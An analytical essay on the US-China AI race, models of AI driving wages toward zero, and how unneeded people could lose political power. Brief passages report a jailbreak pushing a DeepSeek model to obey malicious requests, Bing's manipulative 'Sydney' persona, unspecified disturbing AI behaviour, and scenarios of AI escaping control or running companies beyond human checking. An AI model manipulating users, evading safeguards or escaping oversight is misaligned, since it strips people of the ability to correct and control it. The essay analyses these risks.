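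DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent in a mathematics contest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On hacking problems they scored 32 and 71. An easy test shows little of the difference between two models, because both get nearly everything right.

CAISI deals with this by putting all the results on one scale, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given problem. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 12. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. But if DeepSeek's model solved it 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5's lead would be less than three percentage points. So the eight-month gap and the headline figure of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report by the state newspaper China Daily, can both be right.

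Rankings are even less stable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published its results on 35 tests. It beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12 of them, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models.

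Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best Chinese model on that index scored 47 and the best American model 65, and suggests the gap could widen to nine months. Artificial Analysis had changed its mix of tests since July, so some of the fall may be due to that change. Neither the July news, which suggested China had almost caught up, nor the November news, which suggested it was dropping out, is enough on its own to judge China's position.

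Another Epoch AI estimate is that, since January 2026, models anyone can download have been four months behind closed models, which companies don't release for download. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, but this gap is not the same as the gap between China and America. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, where a lead turns into power most directly.

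### Computing power and copying

The gap in computing power is much wider. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison covers only new production, so it leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle in, rent or already own.

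National totals of computing power also mislead, because no single company has all of a country's chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave this as a reason America might have five times China's computing power and still be only three to six months ahead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A Chinese company may gather enough chips to train one excellent model but not enough to serve everyone who wants to use it.

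Based on how computing power has improved models in the past, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, or roughly three months per doubling. China is only half that far behind, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Chinese companies can also benefit without deception, by buying training data more cheaply a few months after the Americans do or by reading about methods that have already worked. Epoch AI gives an example from biology, where a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

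Copying can bring China close to the leader but cannot take it past, because a Chinese company that drew level would have nobody to copy and would still have far fewer chips. The narrow gap between China and the leader is therefore poor evidence that China is about to lead.

China's supposed strengths elsewhere do not obviously change this. Qian discusses several in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace advanced chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. As for data, Chinese and American companies train largely on the same internet, and only about 1.1 per cent of it is in Chinese.

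China could still take the lead in several ways. American companies might slow down by more than their lead, which is why Amodei wants any US slowdown to stay within it. The US government might drop the export controls, or a Chinese company might, with little warning, find a method that needs far fewer chips.

The premises are hard to satisfy together, however. The swordsmen in Amodei's analogy are three years behind, while the measured gap between the United States and China is well under one year and in America's favour. If a lead of a few months were decisive, America's should already be decisive, and it is not. The best reply is that a few months could matter much more once AI does most of the work of improving AI, because the leader would then pull away faster and faster. That is possible, but the country with the most computing power would be most likely to benefit, and that is currently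 the United States.

No one seems to know how large a lead over China would be enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead and got no clear answer.

### What Chinese leadership would be like

Anthropic's evidence of repression comes mainly from Xinjiang, a region in western China where many Uyghurs live. The company says security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications to control people on a scale that human officials could not have managed alone. It also says China has sold such technology to autocrats elsewhere, who have used it to stifle dissent. More capable AI would make this cheaper, since software could read every message and pick out people for officials to watch.

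This is good evidence that the Chinese government would use AI against its own citizens. It is weaker evidence that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe, because China did not need to be ahead of America to do this. The police can search phone records with a model that is a year old. Even in Anthropic's preferred scenario, China matches 2028's best AI by 2029 or 2030. For people in Xinjiang, an American lead would mostly delay better surveillance. A Chinese lead would make more difference to people outside China, if it gave Beijing power over their governments.

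AI could make a dictatorship permanent, the argument goes, because rulers would no longer need to rely on other people. Dictators have needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to shoot. Amodei worries about an army of automated drones that would obey any order, and he calls the resulting repression "potentially permanent". If he is right, AI would remove one of the main ways dictatorships fall. But leaders would still die, and their successors could still fight over who commands the drones. Permanent rule over the whole world would also require power over other nuclear states, so the case for it depends on the strongest version of the first premise.

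ChinAI questions whether authoritarian rule would spread with Chinese technology. Americans once expected the internet to make China, Russia and Iran freer, but it did not. Ding thinks the fear of Chinese AI repeats this mistake in the other direction, by assuming that a technology carries its makers' politics. This is a fair argument about democracies with strong courts and free elections, but it is less reassuring where a president already wants to silence opponents and lacks the staff to do it.

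Amodei acknowledges that American power could be dangerous too. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and close the loophole that lets the government buy Americans' personal data in bulk. He also doubts that AI will be safe entirely in the hands of governments or companies. Abroad, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would reject AI-powered repression, share chips and benefits, and admit other countries that met its standards.

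Such limits would protect Americans more than foreigners. An American whom the government spies on can sue or vote against it, but a Brazilian or an Indonesian cannot vote in American elections. If the United States were three years ahead of everyone else in AI, it could dictate terms to their countries, as China could with the same lead. There is still good reason to prefer an American lead, because American voters, unlike the Chinese public, can remove their government. But either lead would be a dangerous concentration of power, and how much safer the American one would be depends on how well American institutions hold up.

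Both sides of that comparison assume that the winner stays in control of its AI. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei, who warns that AI could escape human control but assumes the state would control the same systems when he discusses China. Grace (2026) makes the related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for the side that gets there first. If nobody can control the most capable systems, which country was building them matters much less than whether it stopped in time.

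Amodei can reply that the two dangers are separate, and that Chinese companies would take bigger risks. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In one CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests after testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. But the test measures how easily criminals could misuse a model, which is little guide to whether its makers could keep control of a much more capable one. American companies have also had trouble controlling AI. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported some kind of slowdown after AI systems had behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways.

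### Who gains from talk of a Chinese threat

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the Chinese threat a performance that executives and officials use to justify an unpopular industry. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed the building of AI data centres in their area. One of its examples is the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah over residents' objections. He said on CNN that anyone who wanted China to lead should "just stop building data centers". The article presents surveillance and economic disruption at home as greater threats to American democracy than China.

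Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a longer campaign. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, began a message to President Trump with "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

American AI companies stand to lose business to cheaper Chinese models. When Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build the same shopping website, China's Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, El Financiero reports. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching mostly to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. The Trump administration might ban Chinese models, and a ban would bring customers like him back.

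A warning about China can be true even if the company making it profits from it. The industry's interests also differ, since Nvidia would earn more if it could sell its best chips to China. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including his own company's. Andreessen cited the same threat to argue for the opposite. And people with no financial stake can see that the Chinese government censors its citizens and is building up its armed forces.

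Money may have a subtler influence than the critics suggest. ChinAI observes that many of the people best able to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to. That would let weak claims go unchallenged for too long. Outsiders such as Epoch AI and CAISI have measured the American lead, and their figures broadly agree with Anthropic's. The claim that an army could field each new capability within weeks has had much less scrutiny, and without that claim a lead of a few months looks far less frightening.

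## How machines could make human labour nearly worthless

Employers in both countries will be able to buy machines that do part of their workers' jobs, whichever leads in AI. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A paralegal, for example, finds documents, drafts contracts and talks to anxious clients. A machine that drafts contracts takes over one task but can make the others more valuable, because the paralegal has time for more clients. Wages fall permanently only if machines can do nearly all the tasks and companies can build more machines cheaply.

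### How a machine's cost limits a wage

For a single task that either a person or a machine can do, the production function is simple:

output = human hours + (m × machine hours)

Here m is the number of human hours that one machine hour replaces. Suppose a contract-drafting machine costs $10 an hour to run and works five times as fast as a person, so m is 5. It replaces an hour of human drafting for $2, so no employer has reason to pay a person more than $2 an hour to draft.

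Most jobs also include other tasks, however. Suppose each legal case needs an hour of drafting and an hour with the client, and sells for $40. A hundred people working an hour each can finish 50 cases, which bring in $2,000, or $20 per person. If machines do the drafting for $2 a case, all hundred people can see clients and finish 100 cases. These bring in $4,000, which leaves $38 per person after paying $200 for the machines. Automating half the job has almost doubled the wage, provided customers want twice as many cases at the old price.

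Now suppose a second machine can deal with clients, also for $2 an hour. A person then has no work to offer that a machine can't do for $2, so the wage drops from $38 to $2.

The fall in wages would be less disastrous if prices fell too. A case now costs $4 to produce, and competition would push its price down towards that. At that price, a $2 wage would buy half a case, as $20 did at the start. But some prices may not fall. Suppose someone used to earn $800 a week and spent $400 on rent and $400 on everything else. At a tenth of the wage, they earn $80. If everything else also costs a tenth as much, it takes $40, which leaves $40 for a $400 rent. The threat to living standards therefore comes largely from the price of things that machines cannot make more of, such as land.

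### What the main models find

Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, speculate that superhuman AI could lead to a "Malthusian destiny". Thomas Malthus thought population would grow until the land could barely feed it. With AI, the growing population would be machines, which also need land, energy and minerals. If a data centre's owner can pay more for a field than a farmer can, food may become more expensive while wages fall. Korinek and Stiglitz think taxes could compensate the people who lose, under plausible conditions, so they do not treat mass poverty as inevitable.

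Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path of wages in more detail. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, which rises over time. Output needs all the tasks, as in the legal example, but here doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another a little more easily.

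In this model, human labour keeps its scarcity value as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is smaller than machines' share of the total capacity for work. If machines could do as much work as all the people combined, the threshold would be 50 per cent of tasks. If they could do ten times as much, it would be ten-elevenths, or 91 per cent. Below the threshold, adding machines helps workers because each machine needs human work to go with it. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation takes tasks away from people compared with how fast investment makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

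Wages can fall suddenly. In one example, with ten times as much machine capacity as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent soon afterwards.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | An extra 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
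| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, with a long tail of harder ones left over | They collapse early and start to recover around year nine |

A collapse here means that the wage falls to what it would be in an economy with no automation, which is a little over a third of the starting wage with the values that Korinek and Suh chose. In the two AGI scenarios, output grows by 18 per cent a year, but the labour share falls from 66 per cent towards zero because the number of machines grows while the number of people stays the same. Wages can collapse even if machines never learn to do everything, as they do in the scenario with a bout of automation.

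Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse, much as Korinek and Stiglitz feared. When Korinek and Suh add a mineral in fixed supply to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, labour has lost its scarcity value, although some tasks still require people.

In the model, a single household does all the work and owns all the machines, so it gains more as an owner than it loses in wages. This assumption hides much of the harm to people, because many real households own very little, and the model does not show how they would pay for food.

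Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages would settle long after AGI arrives. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. A person's wage then ends up at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If $15 of computing power can do an hour of an accountant's work, the accountant earns at most $15 an hour, however rich everybody else becomes.

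Restrepo measures human labour in computing power too, which gives a simple limit on the labour share:

labour share ≤ human computing power ÷ (human + machine computing power)

Workers can receive at most half of national income when machines have as much computing power as people, and at most 1 per cent when machines have 99 times as much.

Even so, Restrepo expects total wages to be higher than before AGI. He argues that workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive market their pay outside the zone could not be lower than that. The argument fails if production in the zone also needs land or energy and AGI companies outbid the workers for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that wages plus the income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is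 true of society as a whole, but a tenant who owns none of these resources could still be worse off. His result also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose heavily while others gain.

How quickly workers lose out depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough can cut a whole occupation's wages at once.

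### Comparative advantage

People often reply that comparative advantage will always leave humans with work, even if machines are better at everything. The economist David Ricardo argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive in every industry. Each should specialise in the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans, and a person can write one contract or one lesson plan. Writing a lesson plan uses machine time that could have produced five contracts, but uses only enough of a person's time to produce one. People should therefore write the lesson plans, and both they and the machine's owner gain if a lesson plan trades for anything between one and five contracts.

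If machine time costs $1 an hour, a machine-made contract costs one cent and a machine-made lesson plan costs five cents. The person can write one plan an hour, so they can earn at most five cents an hour. That is five times what they could earn from contracts, so they gain from trade, but it is too little to live on.

The argument from comparative advantage is much stronger while machines are scarce. If a chip shortage pushed the price of machine time to $400 an hour, a machine-made lesson plan would cost $20, and a person who wrote one in an hour could earn $20. Comparative advantage would then support a reasonable wage until companies built enough computers to bring the price down.

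Restrepo also points out that machines would not leave a whole category of essential work to people. In Ricardo's example, only one of the two countries has to specialise, and a large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price. If the economy needs contracts and lesson plans in fixed proportions, a growing stock of machines will eventually have to write lesson plans as well as contracts, and the machines' cost will set the price that people receive for theirs.

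### Bottlenecks, new jobs and human service

In the legal example, wages were highest when people did the one essential task that machines could not. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising if enough tasks remain hard to automate and investment keeps up with automation. But high wages for a task also reward whoever automates it, and not everybody can do the tasks that remain. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to have different skills, a shrinking group of superstars could earn more and more while the majority's labour loses most of its value.

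Restrepo thinks that machines will eventually do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. People may keep what he calls supplementary work, which growth does not depend on and which he suggests could include hospitality, crafts and literature. This work might last indefinitely, but it would not bring rising wages. If waiters' pay rose above the cost of automating their work, restaurants would automate it.

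Another reply is that new technology has created new kinds of work in the past. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what one wants from an AI, writing instructions, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do before generative AI existed. A machine with all the basic human abilities could do new jobs as soon as they appeared. The creation of new jobs is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's AI will cause economic obsolescence, but a poor reason to doubt that AGI would.

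New jobs may also be slow to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before new jobs do. Its data track employment in American industries since 1978, covering both established firms and successive groups of new ones. Much of the recovery from automation could therefore happen in companies that do not exist yet.

The most promising reply is that people may want some services from other people. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do every job. Suppose total output today is 100, of which workers receive 66, and AGI raises output to 1,000, of which the machines' owners receive 900. If the owners spend a tenth of their share on human tutors, musicians and waiters, they pay workers 90. That is more than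 the 66 workers receive today, though it is only 9 per cent of the new output.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth an unlimited amount. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks who would insist on a human one. He is probably right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get better. He is less clearly right about weddings or football matches, where the people involved are much of what customers pay for. Whether demand for human work would employ most of the population depends on the tastes of people with money, or on laws that reserve jobs for humans. Workers would need to keep some political power to secure those laws.

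### What has happened to jobs so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for early signs in American payroll records from the company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with, and measured employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

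Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. By June 2026, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

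Firms mostly opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks outright. In occupations where they used it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners.

Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but other differences between the occupations could explain part of this gap. Allowing for remote work reduces it to 15 points, and allowing for education instead reduces it to 9. Allowing for both, and for exposure to interest rates, leaves 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, universities teach a lot of written knowledge, which language models are good at reproducing.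 If that is why graduates are losing out, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the best case for blaming remote work. A beginner at home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly, so firms may prefer somebody experienced. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The paper uses 243 million records of new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

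Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors, based on a comparison of occupations well above and well below average exposure. When the analysis included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The remote-work effect is substantial. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more for financial analysts than for carpenters, who cannot work from home.

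The timing also suggests that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people could do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

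The evidence on graduates is similarly mixed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. It also found that 85 per cent of young graduates worked in occupations with strong recent employment growth. According to Employ America, recent graduates already had higher unemployment than other workers before the pandemic.

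Remote work can explain the start of the decline, but not all of it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, most of the gap they had found remained. Their data also run to mid-2026, when the gap was still growing, while Lambert and Schindler's stop in 2025. Remote work and AI may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could read. On this view, firms that had learned to send junior work to people's homes could later send it to a machine.

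American firms' use of AI is rising from a low base. Employ America cites a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7 per cent of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the figure at between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026. Part of the increase comes from a change in the survey question. It used to cover AI use in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has covered a firm's use of AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

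*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the same survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms were using AI at the turn of the year. They employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms use AI more. Of the firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions. A firm that uses AI in only one function, such as sales, is still far from doing without people.

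So far, this evidence shows displacement rather than economic obsolescence, and how much of the displacement AI caused is still uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment had come through employment, with no comparable change in base pay. Growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of what young workers lost elsewhere, so their total employment fell by only 1.9 per cent, though some of them may be in worse jobs than they hoped for.

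Healthy wages are also weak evidence that obsolescence is far off. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years as machines take over more tasks, then fall quickly. Better warning signs would be falling pay among experienced workers in jobs exposed to automation, or displaced workers finding that machines already do the jobs they try to move into.

### Whether this is still a distant risk

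In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee thought AGI was decades or even centuries away. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent AI researchers, estimated that it might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, though "transformative AI" is a looser concept than a machine that can do every task.

Korinek and Suh based their two AGI scenarios on Hinton's range. If the five-year scenario had begun when Hinton gave that range, wages would have collapsed around the middle of 2026. Payroll data to June 2026 show no such collapse, so that scenario already looks too fast. The 20-year scenario still fits the evidence, partly because it predicts little trouble in its early years.

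Wages might also hold up for some time after somebody builds AGI, because companies would first need enough computers to run it. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, the world's computers have the computing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching 8 billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much.

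That is 16 to 23 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, they would take 33 to 46 years. At one every six months, the recent pace for the largest AI systems, they would take 8 to 12 years. The starting figure relies on an estimate from 2023, so some of those doublings have already happened. Machines may also need far less computing power than a brain. To add two numbers, a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions of operations, while a basic computer needs only one.

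All these estimates are rough, but few put obsolescence beyond the lifetime of people now starting work. A 22-year-old struggling to find a first job in 2026 will be 39 at the end of Hinton's range, with nearly 30 years left before retirement. That date is later than the most dangerous years over Taiwan, if the forecasters are right, but soon enough to matter for the decisions governments are making now about schools, pensions and taxes.

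## Whether people who are not needed would lose political power

Taxing machines, sharing out their profits or reserving jobs for people would all require a government willing to act. Several writers fear that governments would become less willing as people's work lost its value. They argue that governments and companies treat ordinary people well partly because they need them. Workers make the goods, pay much of the tax, and staff the offices and police stations. Governments also rely on most people obeying the law without being forced to. A government that treats people badly enough risks strikes, tax evasion and officials who ignore its orders.

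Machines could remove governments' need for people's taxes and work. A tax on AI companies' profits could replace income tax, software could run the welfare office, and drones could patrol the streets. People would still have votes, legal rights and property, but would have little to withhold if somebody tried to take those away. The argument also depends on the assumption that goodwill alone would not protect them for long, because governments and companies that spent less on people would outcompete those that spent more.

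Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on workers' pay and spending. A month-long general strike would cost it nearly $7 billion. If machines did most of the work and workers supplied only $5 billion of the tax, the same strike would cost about $400 million, and the machines would keep the power stations running.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that states treat people better when they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. But *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two other reasons states came to treat people better: Enlightenment ideas about the individual, and growing wealth, which made it affordable to help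 the poor. AI would increase wealth and might not change those ideas. So there is good reason to think people would lose one of their protections, but not that they would lose all of them.

It is also unclear which kind of need matters most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the argument overall but doubts that taxes are crucial. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz gives more weight to the need for workers and the possibility of revolt. If he is right, the danger comes when machines can replace soldiers and essential workers, which may be long after they have replaced accountants.

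### Who would end up with the power

In 2020, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger described economic displacement as a route to human extinction. They imagined companies that ran themselves, at first in fields such as finance and logistics and later in mining, oil drilling and forestry. Once these companies could supply one another with everything they needed to grow, people would no longer be able to influence them by refusing to work or buy. No single person or company would have planned this, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

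Human extinction would be a side effect of the machine economy's growth. People need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, whereas machines can work on the sea floor or on Mars. If the machine economy kept growing, its pollution or resource use would probably breach one of those limits, unless the companies protected people for some reason other than profit. Critch and Krueger's scenario requires a complete industrial system, from the mine to the chip factory, that can run and expand without people. They did not claim that mass unemployment alone would threaten human survival.

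Drago and Laine are more worried about the people who own the machines. They compare countries that might live on AI to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. AI companies would sell machine labour to every other business, and governments would live on taxing the AI companies. Powerful people and organisations would then have no financial reason to invest in anybody else, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse".

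In this account, power would go to whoever owns the AI companies, the land and the energy, and to the officials who tax them. Newcomers could not rise through talent, because money would buy superhuman talent in any field. At best, everybody would live well, as in a richer and more unequal Norway, but the same families would stay on top. Drago and Laine imagine somebody explaining their high status by saying an uncle had been on the technical staff at OpenAI.

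Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could lose control. They call this gradual disempowerment and trace it through the economy, the state and culture. A company whose managers checked every decision would lose business to one that let its AI decide. Officials would ask AI to draft laws and later to interpret them, until few people could understand the law without AI.

Culture would change because people would no longer be the only ones spreading ideas. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to die out with them, but machines could keep spreading it. An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then take on the same character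 after a few lines of prompting.

Changes in each area would also weaken the checks on the others. Suppose voters asked the state to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. The companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against the plan, as tobacco companies did for decades against regulation. If the voters won anyway, they would come to depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. If voters asked the state to stop AI from manipulating the public, officials would gain power over what voters could hear.

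The three accounts differ on who would control an automated mining company. In Drago and Laine's account, its shareholders and the government that taxes it would have the power. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the shareholders would own it on paper, but its AI managers' decisions would be too fast and too complicated for anyone to check. In Critch and Krueger's scenario, no human would control it, and it would need no human customers. Taxes and competition law might restrain a few rich shareholders, but they would work much less well if the officials enforcing them also relied on machines they could not check.

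The accounts are not independent, since Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine thank another of its co-authors for reviewing their drafts.

### What oil states suggest

Equatorial Guinea and Oman make a useful comparison because they had similar oil and gas wealth and neither was a democracy. Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog showing that each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single ruler from that decade until 2014.

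In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the money, and most people stayed in abject poverty. Infant deaths fell from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand to 9, compared with a Middle Eastern average of 32. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

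So income that does not depend on citizens' work allows rulers to neglect them, but does not make neglect inevitable. Democratic institutions cannot explain why Omanis did better. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers mainly want to stay in power, and that a credible threat of revolt persuades them to spend on the public. AI could make Oman's success hard to repeat, because Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to detect most threats to a government early and drones to defeat an armed uprising. They also point out that a ruler who has bought off the public can always return to repression.

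Whether a country has good institutions before oil money arrives seems to matter a great deal. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, working courts and little corruption. It put the proceeds in a fund that now holds over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not.

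That is somewhat reassuring for the United States, which was a democracy long before it had an AI industry. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norwegians still have jobs, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their government still needs them. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large income from something other than work, but not that a democracy can survive when hardly anybody's work is needed.

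Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. As Saudi Arabia has tried to rely less on oil, it has tried to reform its treatment of women. AI would not run out, and it would keep getting better at the jobs that a government might otherwise train people to do.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provided about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If rich democracies began to depend on AI companies for revenue the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil, there would be good reason to worry, even if nobody had yet lost any rights.

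### What might protect people

Mowshowitz reads the economist Tyler Cowen as objecting that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. If that is right, the systems' profits will go to people, who will be richer than ever. Mowshowitz replies that many owners would let their systems act independently, because those who insisted on approving everything would lose to those who did not. But these owners might lose control and still keep the profits, just as most shareholders today receive dividends with little idea of what their companies are doing.

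The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied with a historical example in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but it mostly missed out on the new wealth that industry created. The example is a useful but limited warning, because by Duvenaud's account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and they lost ground to other people, not to machines. They also owned mainly one kind of asset, and someone with a small stake in every company, including each new one, would have kept up much better.

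Ownership might therefore protect people's living standards for some time without preserving their influence. Suppose people own all of an economy worth 100 today, and later own 1 per cent of an economy worth 100,000. They would be ten times richer but would direct only a hundredth of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if machines outbid people for land and energy and some people could no longer afford food.

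The main weakness in the case for ownership is that many people own very little, and those who own a lot depend on courts and police to enforce their claims. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument that people would lose their property. A machine economy might be able to afford a small payment to every human forever. But he thinks people would still be very vulnerable.

Democracies also support many people who do not work, including children, pensioners and those who are too ill, and pensioners have some political power. This is a good objection to the idea that governments look after only those who contribute economically. But today's pensioners are protected by workers, who are related to them, expect to grow old themselves and could put strong pressure on a government that let pensioners starve. That protection would be much weaker if almost everybody lived on state payments.

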